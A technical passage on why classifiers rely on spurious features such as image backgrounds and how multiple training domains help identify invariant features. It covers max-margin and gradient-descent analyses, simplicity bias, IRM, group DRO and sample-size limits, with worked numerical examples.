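| 62.5% | 75% | 1.10 | 1 to 1 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.41 | 1 to 2 |

The weight of A is 1.10 in every row. The weight of S falls as domain 2 grows but never reaches zero, because S is right more than half the time in both domains. Changing the proportions can therefore change which feature determines the prediction when the two disagree, but it can't remove S from the predictor. Collecting more data in the same proportions only makes the estimates of these weights more precise.

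When the model trains only on domain 1, no example contradicts S, so its weight grows for as long as training continues. A logistic model adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability. If it uses S alone, raising the weight from 5 to 10 reduces the average log loss from about 0.0067 to about 0.00005. A few contradicting examples limit the weight, but the limit is high. If S is wrong on one picture in 1,000, its best weight is log 999, or about 6.9, which is more than six times the weight of A.

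### When the invariant feature is perfect

So far, training has favored S because A is noisy. In many real tasks the invariant feature is not noisy. An animal's shape normally settles whether it is a cow, yet trained classifiers still use the background. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) investigates why, using tasks that ought to be easy. It imposes five constraints on these tasks, each of which rules out a simpler explanation for the failure.

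- **The invariant feature determines the label.** This excludes the running example, where S supplies information that A lacks.
- **The invariant feature has the same distribution in every domain.** Otherwise a new domain could simply contain harder cases. Suppose the true boundary between the classes is at −0.5 but all training examples are at ±2 or ±3. Training then puts the boundary at 0 and misclassifies a positive example at −0.4.
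- **The two features are independent given the label.** Without this, they could fit a joint pattern that holds only in training. For example, the features might always add up to 1 in one class and −1 in the other.
- **There is one spurious feature, with two values in training.** Many weak spurious features can add up to a nearly perfect one. When the researchers added a layer of random pixels to MNIST digits, each pixel matching the label only 55% or 60% of the time, a network's accuracy fell to zero once they fully reversed the match.
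- **The two features arrive as separate inputs.** If one input is the sum of both, a model that uses it for its invariant part also picks up the spurious part.

The running example satisfies every constraint except the first. It would satisfy that one too if A always equaled the label and S stayed at its pooled rate of 80%. S would then add no information, so the ideal predictor would not use it.

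The max-margin classifier, a standard choice of linear classifier, also gives no weight to the spurious feature S. A linear classifier computes a score, w_A·A + w_S·S, and predicts the sign of the score. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights (measured by their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares) that still give every training example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. This puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. Because the data contain all four combinations of A and S, including cows in deserts and camels on pasture, the weights must satisfy w_A − |w_S| ≥ 1. The smallest weights that do so are w_A = 1 and w_S = 0.

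Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. On data that a linear classifier can separate, it approaches the max-margin classifier as training continues indefinitely. So on this four-point data set, the weight of S should become negligible compared with that of A. Nagarajan and colleagues found two reasons why spurious features survive in practice, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

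### Geometric skew

In the four-point data set, every cow is equally easy to recognize. Real pictures vary in difficulty, and the rare difficult ones turn up mostly in large collections. Pictures whose background matches the label form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group. If the minority group is small, it may contain no difficult pictures.

Suppose the shape feature now has a strength of 1 for a clearly visible cow and 0.2 for a cow half hidden behind a fence, with the same values made negative for camels. The majority group contains both kinds of picture, while the minority group contains only clear ones. For cows, the two binding requirements are:

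half-hidden cow on pasture: 0.2·w_A + w_S ≥ 1

clear cow in a desert: w_A − w_S ≥ 1

A classifier that uses only the shape needs w_A = 5 to satisfy the first line. A classifier that uses both features can satisfy both lines with w_A = 1.67 and w_S = 0.67, for a norm of 1.80 instead of 5. The max-margin rule therefore selects the second classifier, although the shape alone separates the training data perfectly. For a half-hidden cow in a desert in a new domain, this classifier's score is 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, so it predicts "camel".

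Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Let r be the norm needed to fit the minority group with invariant features alone, divided by the norm needed to fit all the data that way. In the example, r is 1/5. When the spurious feature takes the values ±1 and r is small enough, its weight in the max-margin classifier is roughly between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. These bounds are loose but reasonable at the extremes. As the minority group shrinks, r approaches 0 and the spurious weight is at least about 1, so reversing the background changes a score of 1 into −1. As the groups become equally hard to fit, r approaches 1 and the spurious weight approaches 0.

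The argument depends on larger data sets needing larger weights. The researchers confirmed this on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, but they treat it as an observation and only suspect that rare difficult examples are the cause. They then tested the consequences:

- They trained max-margin classifiers to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with an added two-valued feature standing in for background color. As its agreement with the label in training rose from 50% to 100%, accuracy on data where it never agreed got steadily worse.
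- They drew a colored line on CIFAR-10 photographs. The color matched the class in half of the training images and otherwise matched one of the nine other classes at random. The accuracy of a ResNet, a common type of image network, dropped by 10% or more when the correlation was gone.
- In a medical data set they made the use of public transport a spurious sign of obesity, with 581 training examples that fit the pattern and 10 that did not. The max-margin classifier was right on 99.5% of test cases that fit the pattern and 57.2% of those that broke it. On the original data, where transport and obesity were almost unrelated, the same method had perfect test accuracy.

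A fourth test produced the failure without any visible correlation between tint and label. The researchers tinted photographs of cats and dogs regardless of the label, making nearly all of them bluish and about 20 out of 18,000 greenish. A ResNet's accuracy fell by 20% or more on greenish test images. The researchers' explanation is that the difference between the blue and green channels is a copy of the picture. A classifier can identify the animal from that copy, but changing the tint inverts it, like a photographic negative. The drop in accuracy was smaller when 10% of the training images were greenish.

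### Statistical skew

Without geometric skew, gradient descent approaches a classifier that ignores S, but so slowly that training normally ends before it gets there. Exact formulas show this for the four-point data set. S agrees with the label at rate p, both weights start at zero, and the loss is e to the power of minus the correct-direction score. This exponential loss behaves like log loss late in training but is easier to solve.

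At the start every example has the same loss, so each has equal influence on the first step. That step changes w_A in proportion to 1, because A is always right. It also changes w_S, because S is correlated with the label, in proportion to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is 0.6 when p = 0.8.

From then on the sum and the difference of the weights evolve separately. After training time t,

w_A + w_S = log(1 + 2pt)

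w_A − w_S = log(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

Solving for w_S gives w_S = ½ log[(1 + 2pt)/(1 + 2(1 − p)t)], which rises toward ½ log(p/(1 − p)) as t grows. For p = 0.8 the limit is ½ log 4, or about 0.69, which is half the weight on S in the running example's pooled predictor.

| Training time t | w_A | w_S | w_S / w_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 4.40 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
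| 1,000 | 6.69 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.59 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

The spurious weight never falls, but it matters less as w_A grows. Because the gradients shrink with the loss, w_A grows only with the logarithm of training time, and reducing the ratio of the spurious weight to w_A from 0.10 to 0.05 takes a thousand times as much training. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio declines at this logarithmic rate in any task that meets their constraints and has no geometric skew, and that it declines more slowly when p is higher.

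This doesn't reduce accuracy on the four-point data set, because w_A always exceeds w_S and the classifier is right even when the background is reversed. Accuracy suffers when a new domain has weaker shapes or stronger backgrounds. At t = 1,000, a reversed background outweighs any shape less than about a tenth as strong as in training.

The same equations describe training on domain 1 of the running example, with A and S swapped. S is the perfect feature there, and its weight grows without limit, while the weight of A stops at ½ log 3, or about 0.55.

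To isolate this effect in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of each of 30,000 digit images, one with a matching spurious feature and one with the opposite. This balanced set of 60,000 has neither kind of skew. They then added copies of the matching images until these outnumbered the others 10 to 1, for a total of 330,000. Repeating an image changes its share of the loss but not the margins, so any new dependence on the spurious feature must come from statistical skew. They did the same with 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, making a balanced set of 50,000 and a skewed set of 455,000. On both tasks, networks trained on the skewed set were more vulnerable when the spurious feature changed. The CIFAR-10 network trained on the balanced set was not completely robust either, and the researchers suspect causes specific to neural networks.

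A common remedy is to repeat minority examples until the groups are equal in size. This removes statistical skew but not geometric skew, because the copies add no new difficult cases.

### Label noise and memorization

Large networks are usually overparameterized, meaning they have more adjustable weights than training examples. They can fit every training label, including wrong ones, by memorizing incidental details of individual examples. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, show that this ability to memorize changes the competition between the spurious and invariant features.

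They consider n training examples, an invariant feature that determines the true label, and a spurious feature that agrees with the true label at rate γ. Someone then flips a fraction η of the labels at random. A linear model also has thousands of irrelevant inputs, which it can use for memorization. It can reach zero training error in two ways:

- It can use the invariant feature and memorize the ηn flipped labels.
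- It can use the spurious feature and memorize every example on which that feature disagrees with the recorded label, a fraction (1 − γ)(1 − η) + γη of the data.

Using the spurious feature requires memorizing n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η) more examples than using the invariant feature. With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.99, that is 10 more examples if no labels are wrong. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, it is only 5 more, 255 instead of 250.

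Memorizing an example takes additional weight, and gradient descent tends toward the solution with the smallest norm. Qiao and Low prove that the spurious solution has the smaller norm, with high probability, if using a simpler feature reduces the squared norm by at least as much as the additional memorization increases it. Noise and a stronger correlation both make that increase smaller, which favors the spurious solution, while more data makes it larger. In a simulation with γ = 0.99, 1,000 examples and 3,000 irrelevant inputs, the classifier was almost perfect on the minority group when the labels were clean. Errors on that group rose sharply with added noise and fell again with more data.

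In the running example, a model that follows the spurious feature S has less to memorize from the start. Out of 1,000 pooled examples, it must memorize 200, compared with 250 if it follows A. More data widens this gap. The running example differs from Qiao and Low's setting in that its background predicts the recorded label, including errors, while theirs predicts only the true label.

Qiao and Low also tested methods resistant to label noise on real image collections and found no clear evidence that they do better there. They suggest one reason may be that the spurious feature isn't easier to learn. For instance, in a collection of celebrity portraits where hair color is correlated with gender, gender (the spurious feature) may be harder to learn than hair color.

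A stronger result about memorization concerns every learning rule, not just gradient descent. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, study two training domains in which each example is a long vector:

x = y·μ_c + θ·y·μ_s + Gaussian noise

The label y is 1 or −1. The direction μ_c is invariant, and the direction μ_s is spurious because its coefficient θ depends on the domain. θ is 1 in the first training domain and has another value, such as 0, in the second. A new domain can have any θ from −1 to 1.

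They prove that, for suitable signal strengths and enough dimensions, any rule that separates the training data by a fixed minimum margin has, with 99% probability, a worst-case error of at least one half, which is no better than guessing. This holds even if the rule can use information about which domain each example came from. In the same setting, a different algorithm that doesn't have to separate the data gets a worst-case error as low as desired.

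The proof has three main steps.

1. The score of a new example depends on how far the weight vector points along μ_c, plus θ times how far it points along μ_s. If the spurious part is at least as large as the invariant part, some θ between −1 and 1 cancels the signal or reverses it, and the error is then at least one half.
2. There are many more dimensions than examples, so any part of the weight vector that isn't a combination of training examples has almost no effect on predictions.
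3. In so many dimensions, the noise in different examples is nearly at right angles. To classify the examples in the first domain with a clear margin, the weight vector has to include a certain total amount of those examples, and each of them brings a piece of μ_s with it. If μ_s is sufficiently stronger than μ_c, the pieces add up to a spurious part at least as large as the invariant part.

A weight vector pointing exactly along μ_c would separate the training data and be invariant, but no algorithm can reliably distinguish it from the many other separating vectors using the training data alone.

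In simulations with 800 examples from one domain and 100 from the other, Wald and colleagues tried five existing methods for learning across domains. These methods improved on pooled training when there were few dimensions, but not once there were enough to fit the training data perfectly. The successful algorithm has two stages. It trains one classifier per domain on half of the data, then uses the other half to choose how to combine the two outputs, requiring the average score for positive examples to be equal in both domains. The second stage fits only two numbers, so it can't memorize the data.

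The two-feature model can't show this effect because pictures with identical values of A and S sometimes have different labels, so no rule that uses only A and S can separate the pooled data. Real photographs differ in many other details, which makes separation, and therefore memorization, possible.

### Which feature a network learns first

A and S are single two-valued inputs, so neither is easier to learn than the other. In a photograph, though, the color of the ground is much easier to compute than the shape of an animal. Researchers call the tendency of networks to favor easy features simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 demonstration by Shah and colleagues. Each input joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough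 to determine the label. The trained networks used only the digit, and replacing the photograph had no effect on their predictions. Neither larger networks nor several standard training techniques changed this. According to the same paper, networks can be made to use the photograph, so the preference isn't a fixed limit on what they can learn.

An attribute can determine the label perfectly and still be hard to read from the input. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, use an earlier model of this, in which each attribute appears in the input with Gaussian noise. Let m₁ and m₂ measure how clearly the invariant and spurious attributes show, and let τ be the relative weight a linear classifier gives the spurious one. Its accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable is below

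(m₁ ± τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂)

with a plus sign for the majority group and a minus sign for the minority. If m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 4, a classifier with τ = 0 is right 84% of the time on both groups. With τ = 0.5, it is right on 98% of the majority and 24% of the minority. If the majority makes up 95% of the data, the overall accuracy is almost 95%, so training for accuracy favors the second classifier even though the invariant attribute never contradicts the label.

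LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a neural network can learn an easy feature first and then fail to learn the true one. Each input is a list of d values, each of which is +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are equal, which is the exclusive or (XOR) function. Neither value alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label with probability 1 − λ, and a network can use it by copying it. The remaining values are noise.

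The network has two layers. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an output weight. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, here a fresh batch at every step. Training proceeds in three phases.

**Alignment.** In a very short first phase, every hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes on the same sign as that unit's output weight. The unit then pushes the prediction in the direction of the shortcut.

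In the rapid-growth phase, the shortcut weights grow exponentially. The weights that detect XOR grow at a similar percentage rate, but the additional constant push on them is smaller than the push on the shortcut weights by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the shortcut alone determines the prediction on nearly all inputs.

The third phase, suppression, takes up most of training. The network already classifies the majority group with a large margin, so those examples produce only small gradients, and there are too few minority examples to make up for it. The shortcut also interferes directly with the hidden units. Each unit is linear on either side of zero, so it can detect XOR only through the bend at zero. A large shortcut weight keeps the unit's input away from zero, so the unit behaves linearly on almost every example.

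The theorem covers a training period long enough for the same kind of network to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. By the end of that period, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group as d grows. The result requires λ to shrink toward zero faster than 1/log d, so it applies only to very strong correlations.

When λ is a fixed number, the true signal can recover. In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough λ, the shortcut weights grew, overshot and then shrank, and around step 500 several hidden units began to learn XOR. The network ended up with separate groups of units for the two features and could classify both groups of examples perfectly, but it never fully lost the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyze an idealized single unit. In that model the shortcut weight settles at the square root of log((1 − λ)/λ), and the signal then grows exponentially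 at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

For λ = 0.2, which matches the 80% pooled agreement rate of S, R is about 0.44. For λ = 0.01, R is about 0.09, so the signal grows about a fifth as fast.

Other recent work helps explain why networks learn the shortcut first. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, summarizes evidence that networks first learn differences between the average inputs of each class, then correlations between pairs of inputs, and only later more complex patterns. This order fits the XOR result, because the shortcut has a different average in each class, whereas the first two values average zero in both classes and predict the label only through their product. However, *Position* cautions that networks may simply learn whatever patterns occur most often in the data, and that the most common patterns in nature may happen to be simple.

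A feature's strength matters as well as its complexity. If the background in the four-point data set has values ±B instead of ±1, the first training step adds (2p − 1)B² to the score through S and 1 through A. With p = 0.8, S contributes more than A if B is above about 1.29. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a simplified model of wide networks learns the spurious feature faster early in training if βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ, which has the same form.

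The training procedure also affects the order in which a network learns features. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), ordinary gradient descent in a two-layer linear network learns the components of a task one at a time, from strongest to weakest. An idealized version of Muon, a newer optimizer, learns them all at once and at the same speed. This removes one form of simplicity bias, but according to the paper, faster learning may come with more reliance on spurious features.

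Two results on batch size appear to conflict but can both be right. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes that gradient descent on the full data set favors shortcuts, while SGD on small batches favors the correct features. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that SGD favors the shortcut. The first result concerns which features survive in the long run, whereas the second covers a limited training period with batches large enough to keep random variation small.

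The amount of training data can determine whether a network stops relying on a shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, which consists of a rule plus the corrections to its errors. A more complex rule shortens the description only if it saves more bits in corrections than it adds in length. Suppose that a perfect shape detector takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a background detector that is right 80% of the time. Correcting the background detector takes about 0.72 bits per example, so the shape detector gives the shorter description once there are more than about 13,900 examples. In the paper's experiments, networks trained on a partly artificial benchmark switched features in the order this theory predicts.

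In the running example, correcting a rule based on A alone takes about 0.81 bits per example, while correcting the best rule based on both features takes about 0.60, so with enough pooled data the shortest description always includes S.

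## What two domains can reveal about which feature is stable

A single domain gives one agreement rate for each feature, and a rate measured once carries no information about whether it changes elsewhere. Pooling two domains leaves the same problem, because the merged data look like one domain in which A agrees with the label 75% of the time and S 80%. At least two different pairs of domains could lie behind those figures:

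- A agrees 75% of the time in both domains, while S agrees 100% of the time in one and 60% in the other.
- S agrees 80% of the time in both domains, while A agrees 90% of the time in one and 60% in the other.

After merging, both pairs have exactly the pooled frequencies in the earlier table of cases. A method that uses only the merged examples must give the same answer for both pairs, so it picks the wrong feature as invariant in one of them.

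Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this ambiguity is general. To demonstrate it, they compared Colored MNIST with a variant they built. In Colored MNIST, the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both training domains, and the color agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the variant, the color agrees 85% of the time in both domains, and the shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. When the two domains are pooled, the frequencies of label, shape and color are the same in both datasets. They then tested four methods on a new domain where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

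| Method | Uses domain labels | Test accuracy, shape invariant | Test accuracy, color invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

LfF trains a model with extra weight on the examples that a simpler model gets wrong. EIIL uses a pooled model to guess how to divide the data into domains, assuming that the pooled model relies on the spurious feature. That assumption holds for Colored MNIST but fails for the other data set, where color is both the more accurate feature and the invariant one. Only invariant risk minimization (IRM) did well on both data sets. It looks for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every domain.

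If nobody recorded which domain each example came from, other information can sometimes replace domain labels. Lin and colleagues use details such as each example's time or place to learn how to divide the data, choosing the division across which the model's predictions are least stable.

### How the second domain separates the features

Domain labels make the two explanations of the pooled data easy to tell apart, because only S's rate changes between domains in the first and only A's in the second. But a classifier can also combine the features, so comparing their two rates isn't enough to determine which predictors are invariant.

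Kamath and colleagues settle it for the two-bit model by checking every case. A and S have four combinations of values, and a representation sorts these into groups that the classifier then treats alike. There are 15 possible groups, from single combinations up to all four together. For each group, they calculate the expected label as a function of β, the rate at which S differs from the label. It doesn't depend on β in five groups:

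- all four combinations
- the two with A = +1
- the two with A = −1
- the two where A and S agree
- the two where A and S disagree

In each of the other ten groups, the expected label differs between any two values of β, so an invariant representation can use only groups from the list. That leaves three ways to sort the combinations: put them all together, sort them by A, or sort them by whether A and S agree. Sorting by agreement uses S, but it doesn't help predict the label because cows and camels are equally common in both groups. The only informative invariant predictor therefore uses A alone.

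This is part of their Proposition 5, which states that any two distinct domains of this kind identify all the invariant predictors. The proposition requires β to be strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes domain 1 of the running example. But repeating the calculation with β = 0 and β = 0.4 leaves the same three representations, so the conclusion also holds for that example.

### Choosing by the worst training domain

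A simpler way to use the second domain is to pick the feature with the higher worst-case accuracy over the training domains. In the running example, this rule picks A, with 75% against 60% for S, and so does a test for change. The two methods would choose different features if S were more reliable in domain 2.

| Agreement rate of S in domain 2 | Lowest accuracy of A | Lowest accuracy of S | Choice by worst domain | Features that pass a test for change |
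|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 60% | A | A |
| 80% | 75% | 80% | S | A |
| 100% | 75% | 100% | S | A and S |

In the middle row, S beats A in both training domains, so the worst-domain rule keeps S. A test for change still rejects S, because a rate that has dropped from 100% to 80% might drop further. If every future domain has a rate between 80% and 100%, rejecting S lowers accuracy by at least five points. Keeping S is a mistake if the rate can fall below 75%, because S would then be less accurate than A.

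Training a model to minimize its loss on the worst domain has the same limitation, because Arjovsky and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to minimizing a weighted average of the domain losses. S has rates of 100% and 80% in the two domains, so its rate in any weighted average is at least 80%. That gives S a log-odds weight of at least log 4, more than A's log 3, so no choice of domain weights can make the model follow A. Their result also covers versions that subtract a baseline from each domain's loss to keep one noisy domain from dominating. A common baseline is the variance of the label, but this is the same in both domains of the toy model, so subtracting it changes nothing. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that learning an invariance can also protect against domains outside the range of the training domains.

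The best-known version for neural networks is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the highest training loss over a set of predefined groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa and Hashimoto, 2019) found that group DRO fails when applied naively to large networks. These networks can fit every training example, so the loss is near zero in every group and the worst group's loss gives no useful signal. The errors appear only on new examples from some groups. Stronger regularization (a larger penalty on the weights, or stopping training early) raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

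The groups in group DRO usually combine the label with an annotated attribute, rather than being domains, and this changes the result in the toy model. Suppose the groups are cows on pasture, cows in deserts, camels on pasture and camels in deserts. Following S is then right on 0% of cows in deserts, while following A is right on 75% of every group. Group DRO would reject S even if S agreed with the label 80% of the time in domain 2, and it wouldn't need a second domain. But whoever defined the groups had already decided that the background was the suspect feature. If the groups instead combined the label with the animal's shape, following A would be right on 0% of cows without a cow's shape, following S would be right on 80% of every group in the pooled data, and group DRO would choose S.

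### Misleading pairs of domains

*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) stresses that a test for change between domains concerns only the observed domains, and that its power to reject unstable features depends on those domains, the sample size and the choice of test. If the two domains have the same distribution, every set of features passes. The invariant causal prediction method of Peters and colleagues then returns no causes, because the empty set is among those that pass.

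Splitting one data set into artificial domains can also mislead. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves have the same distribution, while splitting on an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance. For example, if someone splits the pooled animal pictures by whether A and S agree, A is right on 92% of the pictures in one part and 43% in the other, so the invariant feature looks unstable.

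Even two different domains can hide a change by coincidence. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* gives an example in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2:

X1 = noise with variance 0.5

Y = X1 + noise with variance 0.5

X2 = sY + noise with variance 1

The coefficient s is 0.5 in one domain and 2 in the other. Y has variance 1, so regressing Y on X2 alone gives a coefficient of s/(s² + 1), which is 0.4 in both domains. X2 therefore seems as stable as X1, although its dependence on Y differs by a factor of four between the domains. Squared error averaged over the two domains is 0.5 for each feature, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

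A test that also compares errors, as Peters and colleagues' does, rejects X2 because the error of the regression on X2 is 0.8 in one domain and 0.2 in the other. A third domain with s = 1 would also expose the change, since its coefficient would be 0.5. Two different values of s give the same coefficient only when their product is exactly 1, so such matches between domains are rare.

### Domains outside the observed range

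Suppose the test has worked and A is stable in every domain observed so far. Whether it remains stable in the next domain is a separate question, and Kamath and colleagues show that even unlimited data may not answer it. In their Proposition 7, a parameter θ between 0 and 1 determines each domain, and both agreement rates change continuously with θ:

| θ | Agreement rate of the first feature | Agreement rate of the second feature |
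|---|---|---|
| from 0 to 0.25 | 90% throughout | falls from 100% to 70% |
| from 0.25 to 1 | falls from 90% to 0% | 70% throughout |

Training on every domain with θ below 0.25 covers infinitely many domains, and the first feature is invariant across all of them. Above 0.25 its accuracy starts to fall. Near θ = 1 it is almost always wrong, while the second feature, which a test for change would have rejected, is right 70% of the time.

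Their Proposition 8 rules this out by requiring the probabilities to be analytic functions of θ. An analytic function equals a convergent power series around each point, so its values on any short interval determine it everywhere, and it can't stay constant over one interval and then start to fall. If the inputs and labels also have finitely many possible values, and the possible parameters form a connected open set, then almost every pair of domains is enough to identify all the predictors that are invariant over the whole family.

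The proof uses the same groups of inputs as before. For each group, the difference between the expected labels in two domains is, apart from a denominator, an analytic function of the two parameters. This function is either zero everywhere, in which case the group is invariant, or zero only on a set of pairs with no area. Since there are finitely many groups, if two domains are chosen at random from a continuous distribution, the expected labels of every unstable group will differ between them with probability 1. With infinitely many possible inputs, Kamath and colleagues could prove this only for a continuous range of training domains, not for two.

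The analyticity condition describes domains that nobody has seen, so data from the training domains cannot confirm it. Two domains can refute the claim that S is stable, but the stability of any feature beyond the observed domains, including A, is always an assumption.

### How many examples a comparison needs

The results so far assume exact knowledge of each domain's distribution. With a finite sample, the measured rates of even a stable feature differ slightly between domains, so a method has to decide how large a difference counts as a change. A standard approximation gives the number of examples needed from each domain to distinguish agreement rates p₁ and p₂:

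n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 100% and 60%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.24/0.16, or about 12 examples per domain. The formula is inaccurate for samples this small, and an exact test needs about 16. For rates of 80% and 75%, it gives 7.85 × 0.3475/0.0025, or about 1,090 examples per domain.

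The second comparison needs about 90 times as many examples as the first. The gap between the rates is eight times smaller, which accounts for a factor of 64, and the rest arises because measured rates vary more by chance when they are far from 100%. The figure of 1,090 also applies to confirming, on one set of pooled pictures, that S, at 80%, is more accurate than A, at 75%.

Unstable features can look stable in a small sample. If S's accuracy fell from 80% to 75% between domains, with 100 examples from each, the test would detect the change about 14% of the time. Passing the test therefore shows only that any change is probably too small to detect with that sample.

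Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, study the same issue for models that must learn their own features. They allow a small violation ε of the invariance condition and prove that a sample size proportional to 1/ε² is enough. For linear and polynomial models with enough training domains, the distance between the resulting predictor and the ideal invariant one is at most proportional to √ε. Halving this bound means dividing ε by four, which multiplies the sufficient sample size by 16. Pooled training needs fewer examples to converge, but its predictor stays biased even with unlimited data if the spurious feature is an effect of the label, as S is, or shares a hidden cause with it. If the relation between the label and the full set of inputs is the same in every domain, both methods approach the same predictor, and neither has a clear advantage in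 sample size.

### Separation and several spurious features

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) extends this kind of calculation to many features. Its main model has d input dimensions, of which k are invariant and the rest spurious. All variables are Gaussian, and each spurious feature equals the label times a domain-dependent coefficient, plus noise.

The separation parameter γ measures how much the domains differ. For each set of values of the invariant features, we find the largest difference between domains in the average of any spurious feature. γ is the root mean square of these differences over all values of the invariant features. In the toy model, when A = +1, the average of S is 0.5 in domain 1 and 0.1 in domain 2, so γ is 0.4. If S agreed with the label 80% of the time in one domain and 75% in the other, the averages would be 0.30 and 0.25,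 and γ would be 0.05.

With E domains, the critical number of examples per domain is proportional to

k(d − k) / (Eγ²)

Well below this number, no method can reliably find the invariant features, even with unlimited computation. Well above it, some method can, with squared error proportional to 1/(nγ²), where n is the number of examples per domain. Reducing γ from 0.4 to 0.05 multiplies the critical number by 64, the same factor as for the smaller gap above. If the domains are identical, γ is zero and no amount of data is enough to find the invariant features.

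A large γ is not enough, because it may come from a single spurious feature. Suppose lighting also predicts the animal in the same way in both training domains, but this relation will change in future. Comparing the domains then reveals that the background is spurious, but the lighting still looks invariant. A combination of spurious features can also stay fixed while each one changes. Zhou and colleagues therefore require the differences between domains to cover every spurious direction, which takes at least d − k + 1 domains. That means two domains for one spurious feature, in line with Proposition 5, and eleven for ten. Fewer can be enough if the spurious features change in a simpler pattern.

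Their simulations mostly used 20 features, four of them invariant, and four domains. Raising the separation γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. Picking four features at random would also find 20% of the invariant ones on average, so at γ = 0.1 the method did no better than chance. In a separate comparison, raising the sample size from 200 to 2,000 increased the share from 70% to 100%.

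They also measured worst-group accuracy on three image tasks: a version of Colored MNIST; CelebA, celebrity portraits where gender is a spurious sign of blond hair; and Waterbirds, birds on misleading backgrounds. Each cell shows the change from the low-diversity setting to the high-diversity one.

| Data | Pooled training | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 54% to 76% | 61% to 84% | not reported |
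| CelebA | 76% to 89% | 82% to 90% | 85% to 91% |
| Waterbirds | 68% to 84% | 74% to 86% | 79% to 87% |

The Colored MNIST result is the most relevant because Zhou and colleagues varied the difference between the training domains. When the domains did not differ, IRM was still seven points ahead of pooled training, and that lead can't come from information about which feature is stable. For CelebA and Waterbirds, "high diversity" meant a weaker spurious correlation in the training data. That helps any method, and pooled training gained the most, so these two rows are weak evidence about diversity itself.

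More data also helped. On Colored MNIST with γ = 0.4, IRM trained on 500 examples reached 72% accuracy in new domains, compared with 82% for a model that couldn't use color because it was trained on grayscale images. With 2,000 examples, IRM reached 91% and the grayscale model 93%.

### The cost of searching

Even with enough data, finding a stable set of features may take too much computation. Two features have only four subsets to test, but 20 have about a million and 50 have about 10¹⁵. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* studies the task of deciding, from the exact variances and covariances in two domains, whether any set of features has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both. It proves that no fast algorithm solves every case unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check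 is also quick to solve. The proof translates a standard hard problem, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, into this one. The task remains hard when the two domains contain enough information to identify the invariant predictor, and when every unstable set of features varies by a wide margin.

Zhou and colleagues study a problem in which a few inputs, hidden among many, predict the label, and they assume that no fast algorithm can find those inputs. They use this problem unchanged in every domain and add one spurious feature whose relation to the label differs between domains. The construction needs only two domains. They prove that an exhaustive search can find the invariant direction from a moderate number of examples, but that no fast algorithm can find it if the assumption holds.

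Known results on related problems motivate the assumption but don't imply it. The added spurious feature is also easy to detect, because its covariance with the label changes between domains. The hard part is finding the predictive inputs at all, so we learn less about instability from this barrier than from the NP-hardness result. Zhou and colleagues ran simulations on other data, designed to contain many nearly invariant features. The best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

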